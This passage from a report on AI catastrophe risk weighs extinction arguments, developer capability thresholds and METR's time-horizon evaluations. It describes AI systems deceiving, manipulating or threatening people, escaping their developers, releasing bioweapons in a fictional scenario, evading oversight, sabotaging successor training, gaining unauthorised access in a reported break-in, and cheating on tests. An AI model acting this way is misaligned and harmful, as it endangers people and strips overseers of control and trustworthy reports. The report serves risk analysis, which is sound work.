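They give no estimates, but a made-up example shows why separating p and Q matters. If p were 10% and Q were 95%, the answer would be 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%. The total risk would also include the chance of a permanent outcome without any catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. Someone who, like Nathan Lambert, thinks AI-caused disasters are quite likely but extinction is hardly worth discussing may have a high p and a very high Q.

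They don't say how much weight each factor should have or how to measure it, so their framework can't be used to judge how close today's systems are to any of these outcomes. It is more useful for finding missing steps in an argument. Evidence that AI could bring down a country's hospitals, for example, is not enough to show that it could end civilisation. RAND's finding that extinction would be very hard to bring about also doesn't mean that hospitals are safe.

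### How would it kill everyone?

Marcus accuses those who predict extinction of skipping such a step. He says that even if machines are superintelligent, are trying to take over and can't be unplugged, somebody still has to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone in that camp address the question "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, even though they are in effect predicting a war between people and machines.

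Detailed accounts of such a catastrophe exist, including one in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes its deadliest passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, under the heading "Really? Really?" In the story, a superintelligent AI wins people's trust by curing most diseases and ending poverty, and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

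Pinker finds this scenario hard to take seriously, but it meets RAND's requirements. The factories and solar panels keep the AI going without people, the drones deal with the isolated communities, and the good works beforehand hide its intentions. Most of the difficulty comes earlier in the story, because people would have to let an AI build and own an automated economy big enough to sustain it by 2030.

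Marcus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the best attempt at an explanation, but he finds its explanation unconvincing too. In the book's story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads a virus that causes cancer, so that people give AI more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer this as a prediction, and say they are much surer of who would win than of how. An amateur playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be sure he will lose even though he can't say which moves will beat him.

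The analogy explains why a missing plan doesn't refute them, but it doesn't show that they are right, because in chess both players start with the same pieces. Stockfish would lose to a competent player if it began with only its king and pawns. Whether a superintelligence would beat humanity depends on what resources it started with and how far its intelligence could make up for the ones it lacked.

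Soares's basic argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking is that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them, and that these systems already do things nobody asked for. This is a reason to expect AI systems to have the wrong goals, but it doesn't explain how they would get the resources to cause a catastrophe. His book with Yudkowsky partly answers that question. According to The Spectator, they accept that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, and think it might manipulate them.

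In 2002, Yudkowsky ran an experiment in which a person played an AI that had to talk a gatekeeper into letting it out of a box. The player had two hours and could offer nothing of value, yet at least two gatekeepers let the AI out. This is weak evidence because the gatekeepers knew it was a game, but it is a reason not to assume that people will keep an AI contained just because they have been told to.

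### Karnofsky's arithmetic

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes only that somebody builds AI with roughly human abilities. He argues that such AI could defeat humanity if something pointed it towards that goal, not that it would want to. Karnofsky was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic.

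His argument rests on the difference between training a model and running it. Training takes an enormous amount of computation, while running one copy takes comparatively little. A developer that has just trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of computation to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Round numbers show where such a figure comes from:

- Suppose training takes 10^30 operations, and one copy working at human speed needs 10^14 operations a second.
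- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy that runs all year uses about 3.15 × 10^21 operations.
- Dividing 10^30 by 3.15 × 10^21 gives about 320 million copies.

That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, and the number could grow because the copies could earn money and pay for more hardware. In 2023 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the world's computers might eventually run tens or hundreds of billions of such systems, which would do most of the world's thinking. Karnofsky writes that "we've got a civilization-level problem" if something with human-like skills and a population that large set out to disempower humanity.

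This argument answers Marcus better than a story about cancer viruses because it relies on the familiar fact that a large enough group of capable people can defeat a smaller one, without any secret weapon. But the number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If running a copy took a hundred times more computation, there would be about 3 million copies. If training took a thousand times less, there would be about 320,000, the population of a medium-sized city.

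Sienicki and Sienicki make the more basic objection that the number of copies is a poor measure of what the copies can do. Each copy needs memory, energy and maintenance, and to be useful it needs local information, tools and permissions. Copies of one model may share the same weaknesses and make the same mistakes, so a million copies are less useful than a million different people. People can also turn off the power as long as the copies run in data centres that people own.

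Karnofsky anticipated some of this. He argued that the copies would not need bodies at first because they could pay, trick or threaten people into acting for them, and could use the money they earned to set up computers where nobody could easily reach them. This would require many of the capabilities in Bengio and colleagues' table, including deception, persuasion and replication. The copies would also have to share a goal and keep their plans secret. His argument therefore assumes an AI with human-level skills in every area and the ability to coordinate on an enormous scale, but not superhuman intelligence.

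### Capability is not power

The problem with the chess analogy and the objection to counting copies both come from the difference between working out what to do and being able to do it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, built their account of AI around this difference in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay. They argue that people who worry about superintelligence focus too much on intelligence and too little on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think several things will keep even very capable AI from quickly becoming very powerful.

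Turning a new method into products takes longer than inventing it, and adoption takes longer still because people and organisations have to change the way they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it, the kind of failure that makes buyers careful.

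Greater intelligence would not remove some limits. A new drug still has to go through trials, and a self-driving car still has to be tested on real roads. Some things may also be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, an AI in a box would find it much harder to persuade someone to release it than the 2002 game suggests.

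The last obstacle is defence. Email filters stop most phishing messages, however well written, and defenders can use AI to find holes in their software before attackers do. Companies can give an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, monitor it, and set it to shut off automatically when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such measures, which make society more resilient, to trying to stop AI from becoming capable. They emphasise the setting in which AI is used, much as Bengio and colleagues do in their third condition. Kapoor helped write the 2026 Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser on it.

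The simplest of several replies is that adoption has been fast. According to Bengio and colleagues, general-purpose AI spread through the United States faster than the personal computer or the internet did, and the share of American workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025. But their figures also show that adoption has been uneven, with reported use at 18% in the information sector and 1.4% in construction and agriculture. And an office worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email has not given it any power. To count against Narayanan and Kapoor, the evidence would have to show that organisations are letting AI act without supervision where mistakes are dangerous.

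A stronger reply is that slow adoption restrains only those who wait for permission. Hospitals have to satisfy regulators before they use a new tool, but criminals don't, and neither would an AI that had escaped human control. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a system can gain access nobody decided to give it. Defence remains a good answer in cybersecurity, where a company can fix a vulnerability in hours, but it is a weaker one in biology, where making and distributing a vaccine takes months.

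The physical limits may also loosen. RAND researchers who studied the combination of AI with robotics warn that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from giving a hostile AI a body. They expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and think ordinary security practices could contain much of the danger. But the slow part is building the robots and persuading people to buy them. Once that is done, a hostile AI could quickly turn its capability into power.

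In a paper, the philosopher John Hawthorne and his colleagues reduce the case for human extinction from AI to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise is about power, so showing that AI will become extremely intelligent is not enough to establish it. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect deny this premise for the next few decades.

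In late 2025, though, they wrote a joint article with researchers behind *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI able to match people across the board would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon, but they disagree about whether that will happen. So the distinction between capability and power gives critics a good reason to expect delay, but a weaker one to think that capability will never matter.

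### Catastrophes that need only mediocre AI

An AI would not have to be very capable to do great harm, as this report has assumed so far, if people had already connected it to something dangerous. Nuclear weapons are one example. RAND's study reached its most reassuring result on them, but that result is about extinction, and a nuclear war that left a few hundred million people alive would still be the worst catastrophe in history.

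The RAND researchers describe three ways in which AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. It might gain unauthorised control of them, which would take great skill and weak safeguards. It might mislead the people in charge through propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or a government might deliberately make AI part of the chain of decisions. This last route requires no skill from the AI, because a mistake at a bad moment would be enough if people believed it.

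Simple machines have come close to causing a catastrophe before. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

He was right to be suspicious, and he would usually be right even with a much better system. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. False alarms would still be about a hundred times as common as real attacks, so roughly 99 out of every 100 alarms would be false. Avoiding a mistaken response would then depend on whether the person on duty is still willing to doubt the system.

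There is some evidence that people become less willing to overrule AI. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount information that contradicts them. In an experiment with 2,784 people who were labelling data with AI's help, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when this took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Skills can also fade with AI use. One clinical study found that after several months of working with AI, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. These results are only suggestive for military command, because neither study was done in that setting and officers train for false alarms.

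Other RAND researchers are fairly calm about the wider danger of war. Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care, where it isn't ready, and that people who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its mistakes. If that's right, an unreliable AI with a good reputation may be more dangerous than one that everybody distrusts. The common criticism that AI is far less capable than its makers claim is a reason to act now, by keeping it out of command posts and intensive care units.

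Most mistakes do only local damage, as when a wrong diagnosis harms one patient. An error would need something more to cause mass deaths. One involving nuclear weapons could kill that many people at once. Or, as Sienicki and Sienicki discuss, many organisations could come to depend on the same model and all fail in the same way at the same time. The software failure of July 2024 suggests what that might look like. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The update contained an ordinary programming error, and engineers could undo it within days because they still knew how to run the systems themselves.

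## Which capability thresholds have been set, and which have been crossed?

AI developers have to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Many use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a developer or government treats a system as that dangerous. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, listed twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had reached some of their thresholds, or that they could no longer rule this out.

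### From a route to harm to a threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains most plainly how thresholds are set. Google first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need, and calls that set a "critical capability level". In practice, Google finds the step that now stops people or the AI itself from causing the harm, and describes the ability that would overcome it.

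One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that could help a group create a new biological weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. The hypothetical group has millions of dollars and several scientists with recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic thinks the group's main obstacle is expertise that perhaps only a few hundred specialists have, none of whom it can recruit. A model would remove this obstacle if it could do a specialist's part well enough for the group to carry the project through from design to release.

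A model therefore crosses the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise". Anthropic compares the group with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. Otherwise each new model would seem to add little, because the group could already get help from the previous one.

Someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make an existing weapon lacks knowledge that is much more basic, so Anthropic has a separate, lower threshold for that case.

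If a model falls short of every threshold, the developer can argue that it is safe to release because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Google treats such a model as acceptably safe because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. But this argument fails if the developer overlooked a route to harm or misjudged which step was the main obstacle. A threshold can also overstate the danger. If a group lacks a specialist but faces other obstacles too, it could still fail with help from a model that reaches the threshold.

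### What the thresholds are

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas, with two levels for each: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of that version, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model.

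In the table, a zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. Google's security levels follow a scale that RAND devised for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief would need the weights to run a copy of the model.

| Area | Threshold | What it takes to reach it | What the developer then does |
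|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without people | Unspecified in 2025 |
| | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Filters on harmful requests, access controls, testing for ways round the filters, stronger security |
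| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Stand in for scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and use a new weapon | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to policymakers |
| | Google, uplift level 1 | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |
| Cyber attack | OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | As for biology |
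| | OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Unspecified in 2025 |
| | Google, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Safety case before outside release; security level 2+ |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
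| | OpenAI, Critical | Outdo human research scientists, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Unspecified in 2025 |
| | Anthropic, automated research | Replace all its researchers at up to five times their cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Wide-ranging monitoring of its own development work, security research, outside review |
| | Google, acceleration level 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | Safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 |
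| | Google, automation level 1 | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | As above, with security level 4 |

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Google's thresholds include an exploratory one for AI that manipulates people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

Some of these thresholds are much easier to test than others. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes things a model either does or doesn't do, although people could disagree about how many systems count as "many". Google's assessors have to decide which abilities would produce "additional expected harm", because nobody can measure it directly.

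The thresholds for AI research also differ in how much faster progress must become. OpenAI's second route to Critical implies progress about five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's threshold requires only a doubling of the earlier rate.

Two further thresholds concern loss of control more directly. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels. One of these applies to a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence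 about their safety. This threshold combines capability with access, much as Bengio and colleagues do in their conditions for losing control.

### How the law defines a catastrophe

California's SB 53, a law signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

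The European Union's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely through products built on those models. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, specifies four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

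These definitions include far less severe events than most catastrophe scenarios do. An accident that injured 60 people could meet California's definition. Anthropic, which addresses SB 53 in a separate document, reserves the term for dangers such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". So even if a critic is right that catastrophe in Anthropic's sense is unrealistic, an event that meets California's definition may still be realistic.

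SB 53 requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use, and the Code asks its signatories to define their own tiers of risk, but neither specifies where developers should set their thresholds. Companies' frameworks came first and served as a foundation for these laws, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

### Which ones developers say they have reached

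Developers rarely announce that a model has definitely crossed a threshold. More often they say they cannot rule it out, and act as if it had. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require an affirmative argument that a model was far enough below a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is too weak to reach it.

| Date | Threshold | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4, and applied the safeguards |
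| 2025 | Google, cyber uplift | Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert that comes before the level itself |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, High for biology | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, as a precaution |
| By August 2026 | OpenAI, High for cyber | Rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Critical for cyber | Could not rule it out for Astra |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, automated research | Threshold met, judging by expected future models |

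The Astra announcement came after only a few days of test results. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before. It tightened the isolation of Astra's test environments, paused internal work with the model that did not meet the new requirements, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions. It also planned to have government agencies test the model. The possibility of a Critical rating did not prevent GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

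OpenAI added that Astra took no part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company had rated its previous models High, so agents below the top threshold, Critical, were apparently capable of the break-in. This suggests that a rating below Critical doesn't prove a model is harmless.

### The dispute over Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research caused more argument in 2026 than any other. Anthropic intends it to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Replacing all the company's researchers would meet it, but the dispute concerns the other test, "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

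- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that the automation of research explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that if the trend continues, progress will probably speed up even more.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which makes a ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate would require an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

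In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the catastrophic risk from automated research. Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. It kept its rating of this risk at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

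METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

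In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its "early warning threshold" at that time.

These two judgements are compatible because the research threshold concerns how quickly more dangerous models may arrive. A company can meet it with models that could not cause a catastrophe themselves. METR's review therefore gives some support to critics who say AI cannot cause a catastrophe now, but it weakens the case that AI won't be able to soon.

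Shortly before METR's review, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and had not seen the unredacted evidence. She relied on METR's separate finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and that by the autumn this was mostly because of AI.

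On 10 November Anthropic filed another amendment, announcing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one covers only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

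The word "expects" in the first condition makes this possible and means that the crossing is partly a forecast. The crossing therefore doesn't prove that today's models have started a runaway process. Weaknesses in Mythos 5.2 aren't grounds for dismissing it either, because Anthropic did not base its decision on that model.

The argument in August was over a very small difference. When a threshold is set at a round number, an estimate like 1.97 must be classed as above or below it, even if the uncertainty in the estimate is many times larger than its distance from the threshold. How much safeguarding a company needs should hardly depend on whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1.

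Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally advanced model. That delay would last until Anthropic loses its lead or can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor that will soon have an equally advanced model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. In other circumstances, it says it would strongly consider pausing but does not commit to it.

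### What a crossing shows

A developer that treats a threshold as reached has stopped relying on an inability argument for that danger. Its case for safety now depends on filters, monitoring and security. By the summer of 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position on known biological weapons, so a critic who says that today's models are too weak to help anyone make one is more confident than the companies that built them. (The companies may be wrong, and "cannot rule out" sometimes tells us more about the limits of a test than about the model.)

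The safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against weapons requests had not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap shows that a company can announce the right response to a threshold and then fail to carry it out for eleven months, though it doesn't show that any contractor misused the model.

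A catastrophe also requires much more than a model crossing a threshold. For misuse, someone has to want to do harm, get around the safeguards and complete the steps that the model can't help with. For loss of control, a system also needs the propensity and the opportunity to escape control. Developers deliberately leave most of these conditions out of their thresholds because they want time to prepare. As a result, crossing a threshold designed to give earlier warning is weaker evidence that a catastrophe is close.

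### Developers as their own judges

Critics object that developers write the thresholds, judge their own models against them and revise the wording when they like. For example, the original version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt. A year later Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and preparation, because it had decided that such abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not need stronger safeguards.

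In its original policy, Anthropic also committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI explains. Anthropic replaced that system in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic has reworded the research threshold twice since then, in April and July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI dramatically speeds up progress but the overall pace is still constant or slowing. The change took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for the August report. That timing looks bad, but the explanation is reasonable. If other factors slow progress as much as AI speeds it up, there is less reason to expect a runaway process. Anthropic still declared the threshold met four months later, despite the narrower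 wording.

The competitive argument is harder to answer because every developer can make it. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, reasoning that its own release would then add little danger. This is sensible for a single release, but if every developer argues this way, the least careful one sets the standard. A commentary on the framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the April version as an improvement but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

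At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer, Sam McCandlish, is a co-founder. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway.

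Outside reviewers provide a partial check, but Anthropic largely sets the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

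METR had much better access for its November work on research speed. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster.

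## How do evaluators tell whether a system falls short?

A developer that says its model is below a threshold needs evidence, but it can't safely test whether the model could, for example, start an epidemic. Evaluators instead give the model easier tasks and draw conclusions from its performance. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that something went wrong with the test.

### The inability argument

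In a safety case, an inability argument usually goes like this:

1. The evaluators choose a task that is easier than causing the harm, so that any model able to cause the harm could also do the task.
2. They get the best performance out of the model that they can.
3. The model fails anyway, so they conclude that it can't cause the harm.

A model that can't break into a badly defended test network presumably can't break into a bank, but one that succeeds may still have no chance against the bank. A pass therefore means only that the developer can't use the test to argue that the model falls short, not that the model is dangerous. This is one reason companies so often say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold.

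When evaluators choose tasks, they usually assume that what is easier for people is also easier for AI, but this is often false. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's poor official score on ARC Prize's puzzle games would have been a very bad guide to its ability in mathematics. The assumption is safest when the task is itself an unavoidable step towards the harm.

When evaluators try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation, they assume that nobody else will get much more out of the same model. METR first tries a model on a small set of tasks to choose the harness and fix failures unrelated to ability, then runs the main test. But an attacker may have months to work on the model, or somebody may later publish a better harness. Even a change of settings can make a large difference, as it did for Sol on the puzzle games.

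When a model fails a task, evaluators have to assume that it was trying and had enough attempts before they can conclude that it is unable to do the task. METR runs a model six times on each task. A model that succeeds one time in five would still fail all six attempts about 26% of the time (0.8^6), so six failures on one task are weak evidence of inability. METR reduces this problem by fitting a single curve to the results of many tasks.

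### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR uses that curve to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours, and when the model succeeds, it is usually several times faster than the person.

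METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures the time humans need for each task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4).

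These people start each task without prior context. METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as work a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a computer can mark them.

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, and it plots success against the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale every doubling is an equal step, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from four hours to eight. The curve can be written as

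p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log2(h/t)))

where p is the probability of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, meaning how sharply success falls with each doubling. METR works out both h and b from the results. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is exactly one half.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Take a made-up model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6:

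- For p to be 0.8, the expression b × log2(h/t) has to equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is about 1.386.
- Dividing 1.386 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task has to be 2.31 halvings shorter than 8 hours.
- Since 2^2.31 is about 4.96, the 80% horizon is 8 hours divided by 4.96, or about 1 hour 37 minutes.

A steeper slope brings the 50% and 80% horizons closer together. With a slope of 1.2, the 80% horizon would be about three and a half hours. The example's original slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. In *tdko's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) gave GPT-5's first results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.57.

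The relevant point on the curve depends on how the AI will be used. A company that wants to leave an AI unsupervised needs a very high success rate, and on the made-up curve the 99% horizon is under two and a half minutes. Someone who can tolerate nine failures for every success can use the 10% horizon, which is about 100 hours. Neither end of the curve is reliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks. But the two ends show how the same model can look weak or strong depending on how many failures the user can tolerate.

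Trying again helps less than the curve suggests, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The earlier calculation about twenty independent tries would apply only to the tasks with mixed results.

The 80% figure is ambiguous for a related reason. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique, points out that the figure could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. METR roughly calculates the horizon for tasks of average difficulty. The horizon for random tasks is shorter because a random task may be unusually hard for its length.

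### The estimates so far

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 version of the test. METR corrected an error in its fitting method in March 2026, so later figures for the same models may differ slightly.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
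| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, with cheating scored as failure | 5 to 40 hours |
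| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – |

The last figure comes from METR's 20 November update, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, passes on a report that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of frontier models is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

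METR's January estimate of the horizon's doubling time depended on the trend's starting date. It was 196 days for a trend starting in 2019, 131 days for one starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024. The November figure works out to about 110 days.

The estimated horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Most of the revised estimates stayed inside the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

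### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

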